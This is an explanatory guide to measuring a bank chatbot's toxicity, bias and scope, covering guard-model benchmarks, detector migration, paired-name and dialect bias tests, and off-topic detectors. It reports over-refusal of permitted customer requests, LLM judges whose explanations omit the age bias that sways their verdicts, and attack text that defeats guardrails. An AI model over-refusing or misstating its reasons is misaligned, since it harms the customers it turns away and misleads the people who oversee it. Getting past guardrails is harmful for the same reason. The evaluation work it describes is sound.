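In the same tests, the largest GuardReasoner had an average F1 of 0.84. The largest Qwen3Guard model, which doesn't reason first, scored 0.83 if "controversial" counted as unsafe and 0.85 if it counted as safe. NVIDIA tested its own model with reasoning on and off. On a custom-policy benchmark, reasoning raised the tax score from 0.86 to 0.89 but lowered the general safety score from 0.91 to 0.86. Only a test on the bank's own replies would show whether reasoning helps with its policy.

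A model can also give its label first and explain it afterwards. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes YuFeng-XGuard, a newer Alibaba family that produces explanations along with its labels. In the *RealGuard* tests, its larger model took 34 milliseconds to give a label and another 1.2 seconds to explain it. The later explanation can't improve the label, but it may help staff reviewing a blocked reply.

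The table below shows what appear to be the latest text guard models from six large developers. The dates for Meta's and IBM's models come from NVIDIA's *Llama Guard 4 12B* (2025) and LLM Reference's *Granite Guardian Models by IBM Research*, and the IBM details come from Ollama's *Granite Guardian 4.1*. The sizes of Google's models come from its *ShieldGemma*. Google has a newer model, ShieldGemma 2, but *Safer and Multimodal* (Kurniawan, Zeng and Mullins, 2025) introduced it as an image checker.

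| Developer | Model and size in billions of parameters | Released | What defines a violation | Reasoning or explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama Guard 4 (12) | April 2025 | 14 fixed categories | None |
| Google | ShieldGemma (2, 9 or 27) | 2024 | Four fixed categories | None |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-safeguard (20 or 120) | October 2025 | The operator's written policy | Before the verdict |
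| Alibaba | YuFeng-XGuard (0.6 or 8) | 2026 | Built-in or custom categories | After the verdict, if wanted |
| IBM | Granite Guardian 4.1 (8) | April 2026 | Built-in or custom criteria | Optional |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety (4) | June 2026 | Built-in categories or a custom policy | Optional |

NVIDIA lists 12 supported languages for its model, while Granite Guardian 4.1 supports only English. IBM recommends its main Granite Guardian models for monitoring and spot checks. For guardrails with tight limits on time or cost, it suggests a much smaller 38-million-parameter model that detects hate, abuse and profanity.

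### Two comparisons of guard models

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 guardrails in eight areas, including social media, finance, law and cybersecurity. The researchers extracted more than 1,000 rules from over 150 published policies and had an uncensored language model write examples that broke each rule. For each unsafe example, they generated a safe one on the same topic, which makes the test harder than one whose safe examples are unrelated to the rule.

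The results depended heavily on the area. The table gives the sensitivity (which Kang and colleagues call recall) of six of the guardrails for messages on social platforms and for finance.

| Guardrail | Sensitivity, social messages | Sensitivity, finance |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 85% | 77% |
| Granite Guardian (3 billion parameters) | 82% | 86% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 55% | 61% |
| ShieldGemma (9 billion parameters) | 30% | 1% |
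| OpenAI's newer moderation service | 15% | 9% |
| Microsoft's Azure Content Safety | 13% | 0% |

The finance examples concern crimes such as fraud, insider trading and money laundering. A detector built to find hate or sexual content is unlikely to flag a polite question about insider trading, so the low scores probably reflect different definitions of harmful content more than poor engineering. A bank that bought one of these detectors for "content safety" could still wrongly expect it to catch such questions.

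On the social media examples, the 19 guardrails had an average precision of 70% and an average sensitivity of 48%. The test contains equal numbers of safe and unsafe texts, so a guardrail with those averages would flag 48% of the unsafe texts and about 20% of the safe ones (its false-positive rate). The 20% is a rough figure because the averages cover very different models.

After excluding the weakest models, Kang and colleagues also found that guardrails performed better on whole conversations than on single messages or instructions in 25 of 28 comparisons. The bank should therefore give its detector the customer's message along with the draft reply. Attackers could still defeat most of the guardrails by adding specially written text to an unsafe request. Among the five strongest models, the average success rate of these attacks ranged from 20% against WildGuard to 93% against a 5-billion-parameter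 Granite Guardian.

Wu and colleagues compared 18 guard models and reported their false-positive rates. They collected 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese and had four language models answer them. They chose two of the four because those models had lost most of their ability to refuse, which would give the test enough harmful replies. Three other LLMs labelled each reply by majority vote. People reviewed the cases where none of the LLMs in the majority could quote text that supported the label.

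The larger YuFeng-XGuard model performed best on final replies, with a sensitivity of 89.4% and a false-positive rate of 14.8%. ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 2 blocked too many safe texts, while Llama Guard 4, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard let too many unsafe texts through. In one case, gpt-oss-safeguard misclassified a general overview of investment products as unqualified financial advice, a distinction that matters to a bank.

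A guardrail with a false-positive rate of 14.8% would wrongly block nearly 15,000 of the bank's 100,000 replies a day. The real figure would probably be lower, because the safe replies in the test include refusals of dangerous requests, which are likely to confuse a detector more than a note about an overdraft fee. The false-positive rate seems to depend heavily on the test set. NVIDIA's model wrongly flagged 0.1%, 3% and 6% of three sets of ordinary questions about images and documents, all of which NVIDIA assumed to be safe. At those rates, a guardrail would wrongly block between 100 and 6,000 of the bank's replies a day.

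Neither comparison was designed to test for mild rudeness, which is the bank's main concern. The comparisons can help the bank choose two or three candidates, but it still has to test them on its own labelled replies.

### Toxic fraction and expected maximum toxicity

A detector produces one score per reply, and the bank needs a way to summarise thousands of them. The most common summary is the toxic fraction:

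Toxic fraction = number of replies scoring above the threshold ÷ number of replies

Researchers also ask how bad a model's replies can get. They send each test message to the model several times, because an LLM can give a different reply each time, and keep the highest score for each message. The average of these highest scores is the expected maximum toxicity:

Expected maximum toxicity = sum of the highest score for each message ÷ number of messages

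Suppose the bank's developers send three test messages four times each and use the threshold of 0.8.

| Test message | Scores of the four replies | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Third complaint about a blocked card | 0.05, 0.10, 0.05, 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Question about opening hours | 0.10, 0.05, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Dispute over a fee | 0.75, 0.70, 0.78, 0.72 | 0.78 |

One reply out of 12 scores above 0.8, so the toxic fraction is 8%. The expected maximum toxicity is (0.91 + 0.10 + 0.78) ÷ 3, or about 0.60.

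The toxic fraction misses the fee dispute, where every reply scores close to the threshold but none crosses it. It also counts a score of 0.81 the same as 0.99 and doesn't show whether the toxic replies all came from one kind of message. In live traffic, it includes the detector's false alarms.

The expected maximum doesn't show how often the worst reply occurs. If all four replies about the blocked card had scored 0.91, the result would still be 0.60. The expected maximum also depends on the number of attempts. If an assistant has a 1% chance of insulting a customer each time it answers a message, the chance of at least one insult is about 5% over five attempts and 22% over 25. HELM used five attempts per prompt and RealToxicityPrompts used 25, so their results aren't comparable.

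Detector errors make this worse. Some researchers report a related figure, toxicity probability, which is the share of prompts that produce at least one reply above the threshold. With the bank's false-positive rate of 5%, an assistant that was never rude would still get at least one flag in 25 attempts about 72% of the time, if the errors were independent. The developers should read the flagged replies before acting on a high result.

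The worst case still matters to the bank, even though each customer sees only one reply. If 25 customers a day send much the same complaint, one of them will receive the worst of the 25 replies. The bank therefore uses the toxic fraction to track live traffic and the expected maximum to compare versions before release, with the same number of attempts for each version.

### Replacing a detector without breaking the time series

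Suppose the bank replaces its trained classifier with a guard model that takes the bank's written policy as input. On the bank's 1,000 labelled replies, both detectors catch 90 of the 100 toxic ones. The guard model wrongly flags 18 of the 900 acceptable ones, compared with 45 for the classifier, so the false-positive rate falls from 5% to 2%.

Nearly all live replies are acceptable, so flags would fall from about 50 to about 20 per 1,000 replies on the day of the switch. A chart of the toxic fraction would show a drop of about 60%, even though the assistant's writing had not changed.

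To avoid this, the bank runs both detectors on the same traffic for four weeks. Each night they score the same 1,000 drafts, including any the guardrail blocked. For each draft, the software stores the text, both scores, both thresholds, each detector's version and the policy wording. A team that still uses Perspective has to finish this overlap by 31 December 2026, because it can't get new scores after that.

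After four weeks, the bank has 28,000 drafts. Staff sort them into four groups: flagged by both detectors, by only the old one, by only the new one, or by neither. They label a random sample from each group against the new written definition, without knowing which detectors flagged each draft. Existing labels aren't enough if the definition has changed.

If staff find that most of the drafts flagged only by the old detector are acceptable, the fall in flags is an improvement. If many are toxic, the new detector is missing failures that the old one caught. The group of drafts that neither detector flagged is large and dull to read, but staff have to read from it to find insults that both detectors missed. Because staff will have read a larger share of some groups than of others, they need to weight the results by group size before estimating an overall rate.

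The labels also help the bank choose a new threshold, which it needs because a score of 0.8 from one detector may not be equivalent to 0.8 from another. A later section explains how to choose one.

The bank then runs the new detector over its archive so that the chart can show scores based on one detector and one definition for the whole year. Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to rescore old text whenever they compare it with new results, instead of reusing the published scores. A year of nightly samples contains 365,000 replies. At 50 milliseconds per reply, a detector can score them in about five hours.

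If the bank has deleted the old conversations, it should plot the two detectors as separate lines that overlap for four weeks. The new detector raises about 40% as many flags, but that ratio mostly reflects false alarms, so multiplying the old figures by 0.4 gives the wrong result when real toxicity changes. If 5% of replies became toxic, the old detector would flag about 9.3% of all replies and the new one about 6.4%, but multiplying the old figure by 0.4 would give only 3.7%.

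Former Perspective users who never ran it alongside their new detector can still compare the two. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so a team can run its new detector on the same texts and see where the results differ. The release contains identifiers instead of the texts, so the team has to obtain the original datasets, and some records may no longer be available.

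After the switch, the bank keeps its 1,000 labelled replies as a control set and rescores them every month. If the results change and the bank hasn't changed the detector, the supplier has probably updated it. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend a similar control set for public benchmarks.

*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) describes a test for whether updating a language model has damaged its guardrail probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal activity. The test keeps the threshold fixed and compares the false-positive rate on the same acceptable items before and after the update. The guardrail counts as damaged if the rate has at least doubled or has fallen by half or more.

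For the bank's new detector, which wrongly flags 18 of the 900 acceptable replies, this would mean either at least 36 false alarms or at most nine. A drop in false alarms may mean that the detector is flagging less of everything, in which case it will also miss more insults. The bank therefore checks how many of the 100 toxic replies the detector still catches before it accepts the update.

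## Measuring bias across users and groups

Bias is seldom visible in a single reply, as in the earlier example of the disputed fee. A guardrail can catch a slur or an open stereotype, but it cannot catch a tendency to explain the steps to some customers and send others to a branch. Two different replies to the same question prove little, because the difference may be due to chance. It becomes evidence of bias only if one group gets the worse answer more often and the questions its members asked don't explain why.

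The bank can test whether its assistant helps some groups better than others by sending it pairs of messages that differ only in a name or group term. It can also compare how often the assistant refuses requests from different groups of real customers. The bank can use an LLM judge to check for stereotypes and political slant, which can show in the wording of a single reply.

### Paired testing

The method comes from research on hiring. In 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published an experiment in which they applied for thousands of jobs as fictitious people. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) recounts that applications with white-sounding names such as Emily or Greg drew 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names such as Lakisha or Jamal.

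The bank's developers can run the same experiment on the assistant. They take 2,000 past customer messages and remove the personal details. The application normally passes the signed-in customer's name to the model, so they run each message twice, changing only the name, from one common in one group to one common in another. They use a few dozen names per group so that no single name decides the result. For each run they record whether the assistant refused, whether it passed the customer to a person, how long the reply was and how courteous it sounded. Then they count the pairs in which the outcomes differ, separately for each direction.

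A difference in results between two sets of names doesn't show which association caused it. *AgentFairBench* (2026) points out that names that signal race also signal social class and familiarity, and that no name-based test can fully separate them. Developers can instead state the group outright, as *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) does by putting a line such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional" before each task. This makes the intended group clearer, but it is less realistic, because few people describe themselves this way when they contact, for example, their bank.

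The two versions may also differ by accident. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) examined 9,450 prompts, in groups of five that shared an age and gender but differed by race. With the race term removed, the five prompts should have been identical, but in 91% of the groups they weren't. The bank can avoid this by letting software make the substitution and then comparing the two texts.

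Changing only the group mentioned in a prompt can still give a misleading measure of bias, because LLMs also react to small changes of wording that have nothing to do with groups. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they reworded one sentence and left the gender alone, it changed 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable rate. They also repeated an earlier study that had found models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 comparisons showed a larger effect than rewording did, and none of the five involved gender.

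The bank should therefore run a third version of each message, reworded but with the same meaning. The rewording should change about as much text as the name swap does, because models change more answers when more words change. This control can be too strict, since a paraphrase may shift the meaning slightly, and Yang and colleagues warn against treating a null result as proof of no bias.

Some effects remain visible even with the control. In biographies of professors and nurses, changing the person's gender to female cut a model's odds for "professor" by about 40%. The change altered the final answer in only 0.7% more cases than rewording did, so a count of changed answers would have made the bias look negligible. Measuring the odds requires access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide.

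### Users' names in ChatGPT

In 2024, OpenAI ran paired tests on messages from real users. ChatGPT can store a user's name, and at the time it had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats. Eloundou and colleagues collected the first messages from 1.1 million English chats by paying users, then generated answers from six models under different stored names. They compared women's names with men's, and white-sounding names with Asian, Black and Hispanic ones.

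GPT-4o judged each pair of answers without being told which name had produced which. It decided whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype, and if so, which way round. It judged each pair twice, with the order of the answers reversed, because judges can favour whichever answer comes first.

Some pairs will fit a stereotype by chance. One message asked for projects for "ECE", which ChatGPT took to mean either education or engineering. If it chose each meaning half the time whatever the name, a quarter of pairs would give the woman education and the man engineering, and another quarter would do the reverse. The researchers therefore subtracted one from the other:

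Net stereotype rate = (pairs that fit the stereotype − pairs that reverse it) ÷ all pairs

In this example the net rate is 25% − 25%, or zero.

On a random sample of chats, the net rate for gender was below 0.1% for every model. Requests to write a story, which leave the model the most freedom, produced higher rates. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the six, exceeded 2% on them, while the other five stayed below 1% on every task. For GPT-4o mini, then OpenAI's most widely used model, the researchers found no significant differences between groups in accuracy, clarity or other measures of quality. Versions of the models from before the final stage of training showed roughly 3 to 12 times as much stereotyping.

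The results for gender are more reliable than those for race. The judge's ratings correlated at 0.86 with people's ratings for gender, but only at 0.67 for Black and white names and 0.34 for Hispanic and white names. The test used only the first message of each chat, so it would have missed worse help later on. It also kept each user's wording the same, so it couldn't show how ChatGPT treats people who write differently. The six models tested are now old, but OpenAI lists a "First-Person Fairness Evaluation" in its safety documentation for the much later GPT-5.6.

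### Dialects in Amazon's shopping assistant

In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) tested Rufus, the shopping assistant in Amazon's app, without Amazon's help and found that differences in writing can matter a great deal. They used a rule-based tool to rewrite Amazon's published example questions in Appalachian, Chicano, African American, Indian and Singaporean English. They also included versions in lower case, without punctuation and with typing errors, for a total of 720 prompts. They entered each prompt by hand and marked whether the answer was wrong or unsure.

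Rufus gave significantly more wrong answers to prompts in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to the standard American versions. Much of the problem came from prompts that left out the verb "is", as speakers of African American and Singaporean English often do. When a prompt about a specific product included the verb, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus got 6 of 108 wrong (6%). When the verb was missing, it got 25 of 36 wrong (69%) because it searched for other products instead of answering.

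A toxicity check would have passed all of these replies. The bank could run a similar test with the kinds of English its customers write. Real customer messages would be preferable, because the tool only approximates how people write. For example, it left many of the Chicano English prompts unchanged. Harvey and colleagues say their results show bias against text in a dialect, which isn't quite the same as bias against its speakers. Amazon may also have changed Rufus since the test.

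### Published benchmarks and LangFair

Choosing a model with a good score on a public bias benchmark would not let the bank skip this work. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) compared common benchmarks with tests based on realistic use. It found that choosing the least biased model on the benchmarks was no better than chance at finding the least biased one in realistic use. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025) found that widely used evaluation methods ranked the same models differently.

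One reason is that the result depends heavily on the prompts. In *Bring Your Own Prompts* (Bouchard, 2024), a classifier marked 28% of answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as stereotypical when the prompts asked whether it agreed with opinions about a gender, and 5% when the prompts were harmless sentence openings. The model mattered too, since Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 11% on the gender prompts. But the bank wouldn't learn much from these figures about bias in answers to questions on overdrafts.

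LangFair, an open-source toolkit, lets developers run such tests on their own prompts. They supply a sample of prompts and a connection to the model. The software swaps words that refer to a group, such as "he" and "she", collects answers to both versions and measures how much the answers differ in wording, meaning and sentiment. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, who work for the US healthcare company CVS Health, maintain the toolkit. Their paper, *LangFair* (2025), includes a guide to choosing metrics. Testing dialects would require another tool to rewrite the prompts.

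These similarity scores need the same rewording control as other paired tests. In Bouchard's experiments with five models, paired answers had an average similarity of about 0.9 for conversation summaries, but only 0.51 to 0.57 for open-ended prompts such as "The man should work as". Bouchard interprets the low scores as evidence that the models treat groups differently, but answers to an open-ended prompt vary even when the prompt stays the same.

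### Comparing groups in the logs

Paired tests show how the assistant responds to messages that developers chose. To see how it treats real customers, the bank compares outcome rates between groups in its logs. It starts with a grouping it already has, such as age from dates of birth. It draws a random sample of conversations from each group and counts the refusals and transfers to staff. It can also compare the average length of replies and their tone, as scored by a detector.

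Suppose the assistant refused 80 of 2,000 conversations with customers under 65, or 4.0%, and 100 of 2,000 with customers aged 65 and over, or 5.0%. With p₁ and p₂ for the two rates and n₁ and n₂ for the numbers of conversations, the difference and its approximate 95% confidence interval are:

Difference = p₂ − p₁

95% confidence interval = (p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

The interval is a range calculated so that, over many repeated samples, 95% of such ranges would contain the true difference. Here the part after the ± sign is

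1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96/2,000 + 0.05 × 0.95/2,000) = 0.013

so the interval runs from −0.3 to 2.3 percentage points. The assistant may be refusing older customers no more often than younger ones, or it may be refusing them more than half as often again. The sample is too small to tell.

How large a sample the bank needs depends on the smallest gap it cares about and how sure it wants to be of finding it. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap between 4.0% and 5.0%, the usual formula is:

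Conversations per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

This gives about 6,700 per group. For a 90% chance, 1.28 replaces 0.84 and the answer is about 9,000. If a sample of about 3,300 per group showed exactly 4.0% and 5.0% again, its interval would just exclude zero. But a new sample would often show a smaller gap, so the bank would have only about an even chance of detecting the difference.

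With 100,000 conversations a day, the bank can collect 6,700 from a large group in a day. Collecting that many from a group that accounts for 0.5% of conversations would take about two weeks. Detecting larger gaps takes far fewer conversations. For the missing verb in the Rufus test, the formula gives a difference of 64 points, with an interval from about 48 to 80. The interval is rough because many of the prompts were variants of the same question.

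Pairing also reduces the number of messages needed. Suppose the developers' test on 2,000 messages produced the same totals, with 80 refusals under one set of names and 100 under the other. If the assistant refused 70 of the messages under both, then 10 were refused only with the first set and 30 only with the second. The 70 shared refusals no longer add to the uncertainty, so the interval for the same one-point gap runs from 0.4 to 1.6 points and excludes zero. On the bank's usual test set of 500 messages, the same proportions would give an interval of −0.2 to 2.2 points, which includes zero, so the result would be inconclusive.

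The bank also has to allow for the number of comparisons it makes. If it checks four outcomes for five groups and no real differences exist, then, assuming the 20 intervals are independent, the chance that at least one excludes zero is about 64%. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the accepted 5% error rate by the number of comparisons, so the bank would use 99.75% intervals instead of 95% ones.

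### When groups ask for different things

If a larger sample confirms that the assistant refuses older customers more often, the cause may be what they ask. The system prompt forbids investment advice, so the assistant should refuse requests for it. Suppose such requests make up 2% of younger customers' conversations and 3% of older customers', and the assistant refuses all of them plus 2% of everything else in both groups. The refusal rates would be 4.0% and 4.9%, which accounts for almost the whole gap even though the assistant treats the same request the same way in both groups.

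The assistant is unfair if fairness means equal refusal rates, but fair if it means equal error rates, because it wrongly refuses 2% of permitted requests in both groups. It can't satisfy both definitions while older customers ask for investment advice more often, because equalising the refusal rates would require it to make more mistakes with one group than with the other.

Bouchard recommends choosing a metric based on the kind of decision. Equal rates may be right for screening job applicants, but not for predicting a disease that is more common in one group. If the goal is equal error rates and the decision is whether to help someone, the important error is failing to help a person who should have been helped. The bank would therefore compare how often the assistant refuses permitted requests in each group, which requires staff or a judge to mark each refusal as right or wrong.

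The total rate is still worth checking, because a rule can itself be unfair. If the assistant refused to talk to anyone managing a relative's account, it could apply the rule perfectly and still shut out many older customers who depend on that help.

### Customers whose group the bank doesn't know

The bank knows its customers' ages but probably not their ethnicity, religion or disabilities. It could guess ethnicity from names, but Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that names don't reliably reveal such traits. Wrong guesses also make a gap look smaller. If a fifth of each guessed group belonged to the other, a true gap of one point would appear as 0.6 points, and the bank would need nearly three times as many conversations to detect it.

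Guessing a customer's ethnicity may also be unlawful, because it creates a sensitive record from information the customer never supplied. The 2026 EU regulation described earlier allows such data to be processed to detect bias only where strictly necessary. A bank that could answer the same question with invented names may struggle to show that it needs to guess real customers' ethnicity.

The bank can instead use paired tests, which require no information about real customers' groups. It can also group its logged messages by features of the text, such as missing verbs or frequent spelling mistakes, though this will show a problem with a way of writing, not with a particular group. Or it can invite customers to state their ethnicity or disability for this purpose, but those who agree may not be typical.

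Privacy also limits who can read the conversations. In OpenAI's study of names, the researchers removed personal details, used only chats for which such analysis was permitted, and had the judge turn private chats into totals. People checked the judge's ratings only on examples based on public datasets. This protected users, but as a result the judge was checked on different conversations from those behind the main results, and outsiders can't reproduce the figures. The bank faces the same trade-off. It can keep group data separate from message text and report totals only for groups large enough to hide any individual, but some small groups will then go unmonitored.

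### Grading single replies for stereotypes and political slant

Some bias is visible in a single reply. To measure it, the operator defines the bias, has people label some examples, adjusts an LLM judge's instructions until its labels match theirs, and then runs the judge on test messages or logged replies. LangFair's "stereotype fraction" is the share of replies that a trained classifier, rather than a judge, scores at least 0.5 for stereotyping.

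Political slant matters less for a bank's assistant than for a general one, but measuring it shows how much the result depends on how bias is defined. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal one to an emotionally charged conservative one. A judge model, GPT-5 thinking, scores each reply from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing to answer without good reason.

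The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, while the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Charged questions produced more bias than neutral ones, which produced little, and charged liberal questions had the largest effect. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity didn't score zero, so a small score doesn't necessarily mean a reply is slanted.

OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of live traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies showed signs of political bias. It attributes this partly to how rarely people ask slanted political questions. If only 1% of replies concerned politics, a rate of 0.01% across all replies would mean that 1% of political replies showed signs of bias. At rates this low, the judge's mistakes can also distort the estimate. A later section explains how to correct for them.

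Some bias can also be visible only when two replies are compared. A model might write a persuasive essay for one party and a few bullet points for the other, and each might look acceptable alone. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) therefore used 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political positions, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge whether each model had helped both sides equally well. The scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for xAI's Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

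Both companies used their own models to grade their own models. Anthropic repeated part of its test with GPT-5 as the judge, which agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of the verdicts about whether help was equal. People agreed with each other only 85% of the time in a similar exercise. The high agreement suggests that the grading is consistent, but two judges with the same slant would also agree. Users may see the models differently. Harrison (2025), writing for Stanford's business school, reports a study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models.

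### Bias in the judge

A judge can treat groups unequally, just as some toxicity detectors penalise identity terms. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had three recent models score the writing quality of four documents from 0 to 10. The text of each document stayed the same, but the filename varied, with names such as "Document_from_Sergey" and "Document_from_Chen". On average, Gemini 4 Argon scored the Chen version 0.05 points lower than the Sergey version, a negligible difference. But it scored the Chen version 0.24 points higher on one document and 0.35 points lower on another. The bank should therefore test its judge on each common type of request, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the average.

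An LLM judge's explanations may not reveal its bias. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), changing the stated age of a text's author shifted the judges' verdicts, but their explanations almost never mentioned age. Labels for the author's gender had little effect.

The simplest precaution is to withhold the customer's name and group from the judge. When OpenAI's researchers included in the judge's prompt which group had received which answer, it labeled almost any difference a harmful stereotype, often even when the answers were swapped between the groups. Hiding the groups reduced the problem.

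However, the bank can't hide a reply's language from the judge. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites several studies in which judges gave lower scores to text in languages with little training data. Suppose the assistant is equally courteous in English and Welsh, but the judge wrongly marks 3% of courteous English replies and 5% of courteous Welsh ones as curt. The bank would see a gap of about two percentage points, caused entirely by the judge. To detect this, the bank needs staff who read each language to label a sample of replies in that language, and it has to calculate the judge's error rates for each language separately.

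## Detecting off-topic requests and irrelevant answers

The bank lists scope and relevance as separate properties, and a conversation can pass the check for one and fail the check for the other. A scope detector compares the customer's request with the system prompt to decide whether the assistant should deal with it, while a relevance detector compares the reply with the request to decide whether it answers what the customer asked.

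| Request | Reply | Request in scope? | Reply relevant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Why did you take £30 from me yesterday?" | "It was an overdraft fee. You can dispute it in the app." | Yes | Yes |
| "Why did you take £30 from me yesterday?" | "Our branches open at nine on weekdays." | Yes | No |
| "Should I put my savings into shares?" | "Yes, a low-cost index fund would suit you." | No | Yes |
| "Should I put my savings into shares?" | "I can't give investment advice, but I can explain our savings accounts." | No | No, but it is the right reply |

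If the bank measured only relevance, it would count the forbidden investment advice as a success and the correct refusal as a failure.

### How the GovTech detector works

Singapore's Government Technology Agency has used an off-topic detector in its own LLM applications since September 2024. In *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024) describe how they built it without any messages from real users. They call a request off-topic if it is irrelevant to the domain or scope set by the system prompt. The detector takes the system prompt and the request and returns the probability that the request is off-topic. Because it reads the system prompt, the same detector can serve different applications without retraining. For example, a request for a Python program is off-topic for a healthcare-policy assistant but not for a coding assistant.

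To get training data, the researchers had GPT-4o write system prompts and, for each one, both on-topic and off-topic requests. This produced more than 2 million labelled pairs, half of them off-topic. To vary the pairs, they changed the domain and style of the system prompts, put random seed words in their instructions to GPT-4o, and asked for edge cases such as requests that were very short, several paragraphs long or in other languages.

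They then trained two small models on part of this data. Their "bi-encoder" turns the system prompt and the request into separate embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. Further trained layers compare the two embeddings and produce the probability. Their "cross-encoder" instead processes the two texts joined together, so it can relate any word in the request to any word in the system prompt from the start.

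Chua and colleagues recommend the bi-encoder for long system prompts and say the cross-encoder is usually more accurate on shorter ones. In their experiments, even the bi-encoder received only about the first 1,000 tokens of a text. If the bank used that limit and its ban on investment advice came later in the system prompt, the detector would not receive the ban.

### Results on synthetic and outside data

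The researchers compared their two models with simpler methods on 17,201 synthetic pairs that they had kept out of training.

| Method | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned cross-encoder | 99% | 99% |
| Fine-tuned bi-encoder | 95% | 99% |
| GPT-4o mini, asked to classify the request | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-4o, told in its prompt to refuse off-topic requests | 97% | 94% |
| Comparison with six labelled examples | 63% | 94% |
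| Embedding similarity | 42% | 97% |
| Cross-encoder without fine-tuning | 93% | 53% |

The embedding-similarity method flags a request if its embedding is too far from the system prompt's. It found only 42% of the off-topic requests, probably because many on-topic requests don't resemble the system prompt either. For example, the on-topic question "Why did you take £30 from me yesterday?" has little in common with the system prompt "Help with accounts, cards and payments". A threshold loose enough to let that question through will also let through many off-topic ones.

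GPT-4o did almost as well without a separate detector, but it raised more false alarms. If half the test pairs were off-topic, these figures imply that GPT-4o refused about 6% of on-topic requests and the cross-encoder flagged about 1%. At the bank, those rates would affect roughly 6,000 and 1,000 customers a day.

On data from other sources, the cross-encoder mostly did worse, while the bi-encoder's results were mixed. The cross-encoder's sensitivity fell to 94% on pairs written by Llama 3.1 405B instead of GPT-4o. The researchers also took harmful requests from existing datasets and paired each with a random system prompt from their own data. The cross-encoder, which had done better than the bi-encoder on synthetic data, caught 83% of the requests from HarmBench, 78% from TrustLLM and 74% from a set of localised harmful requests. The bi-encoder caught 99%, 97% and 86%.

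These datasets test whether the detector catches harmful requests, which are off-topic for almost any narrow assistant, but not how often it would turn away ordinary customers. A fourth dataset, JailbreakBench, includes harmless requests as well. The cross-encoder had an F1 of 0.72 on it and the bi-encoder 0.83. But the harmless requests also had random system prompts, so many were probably off-topic too, and some of the "false alarms" may have been correct.

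On an NVIDIA T4, a modest graphics processor, the bi-encoder took 27 milliseconds per pair and the cross-encoder took 31, both well within the bank's 200-millisecond limit.

The bank's main difficulty is that investment advice is close to its permitted subjects. "Should I move my savings into shares?" has most of the same words as "How do I move my savings into my current account?" Many of the off-topic requests in the training data had nothing to do with the system prompt, such as a request for a Python program, so good results on them don't prove that the detector can make this finer distinction. The bank's staff should write several hundred borderline requests, both permitted and forbidden, and test the detector on them.

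They could also use such examples to define the scope. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2025) includes prompts in which GPT-4o compares a new question with example questions instead of with a system prompt. This may suit a rule that is easier to illustrate than to state, though the examples will need updating whenever the bank adds a service.

### The harm from refusing permitted requests

A bank's scope detector might flag the message "My mother died on Tuesday and I don't know what to do" because it doesn't mention an account, a card or a payment. But the bank can help by explaining how to notify it of a death and what will happen to the account. Another customer writes from abroad that a thief has taken their bag and they can't pay for their hotel. If the detector treats this as a travel question, the thief has more time to use the customer's card.

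Letting an off-topic request through often does little harm. If the bank's assistant writes someone a pancake recipe, the bank loses a fraction of a penny and may look a little unprofessional. But a customer who follows investment advice from the assistant could lose savings. The bank therefore blocks a request only when the detector finds that it asks for investment advice. If a request merely seems unrelated to banking, the assistant asks what the customer needs and offers to pass them to a person.

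Chua and colleagues report typical thresholds of 0.4 to 0.6 in their agency's applications. A later section explains how to choose a threshold and why most flags can be false when off-topic requests are rare.

*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes a scope detector trained only on permitted requests and warns that its wrong refusals could fall unevenly across user groups or topics. If the bank's training examples include thousands of questions about card payments but very few about managing a relative's account, the detector could reject permitted questions about relatives' accounts because they are uncommon. The bank should therefore compare wrong refusals across topics and languages as well as customer groups.

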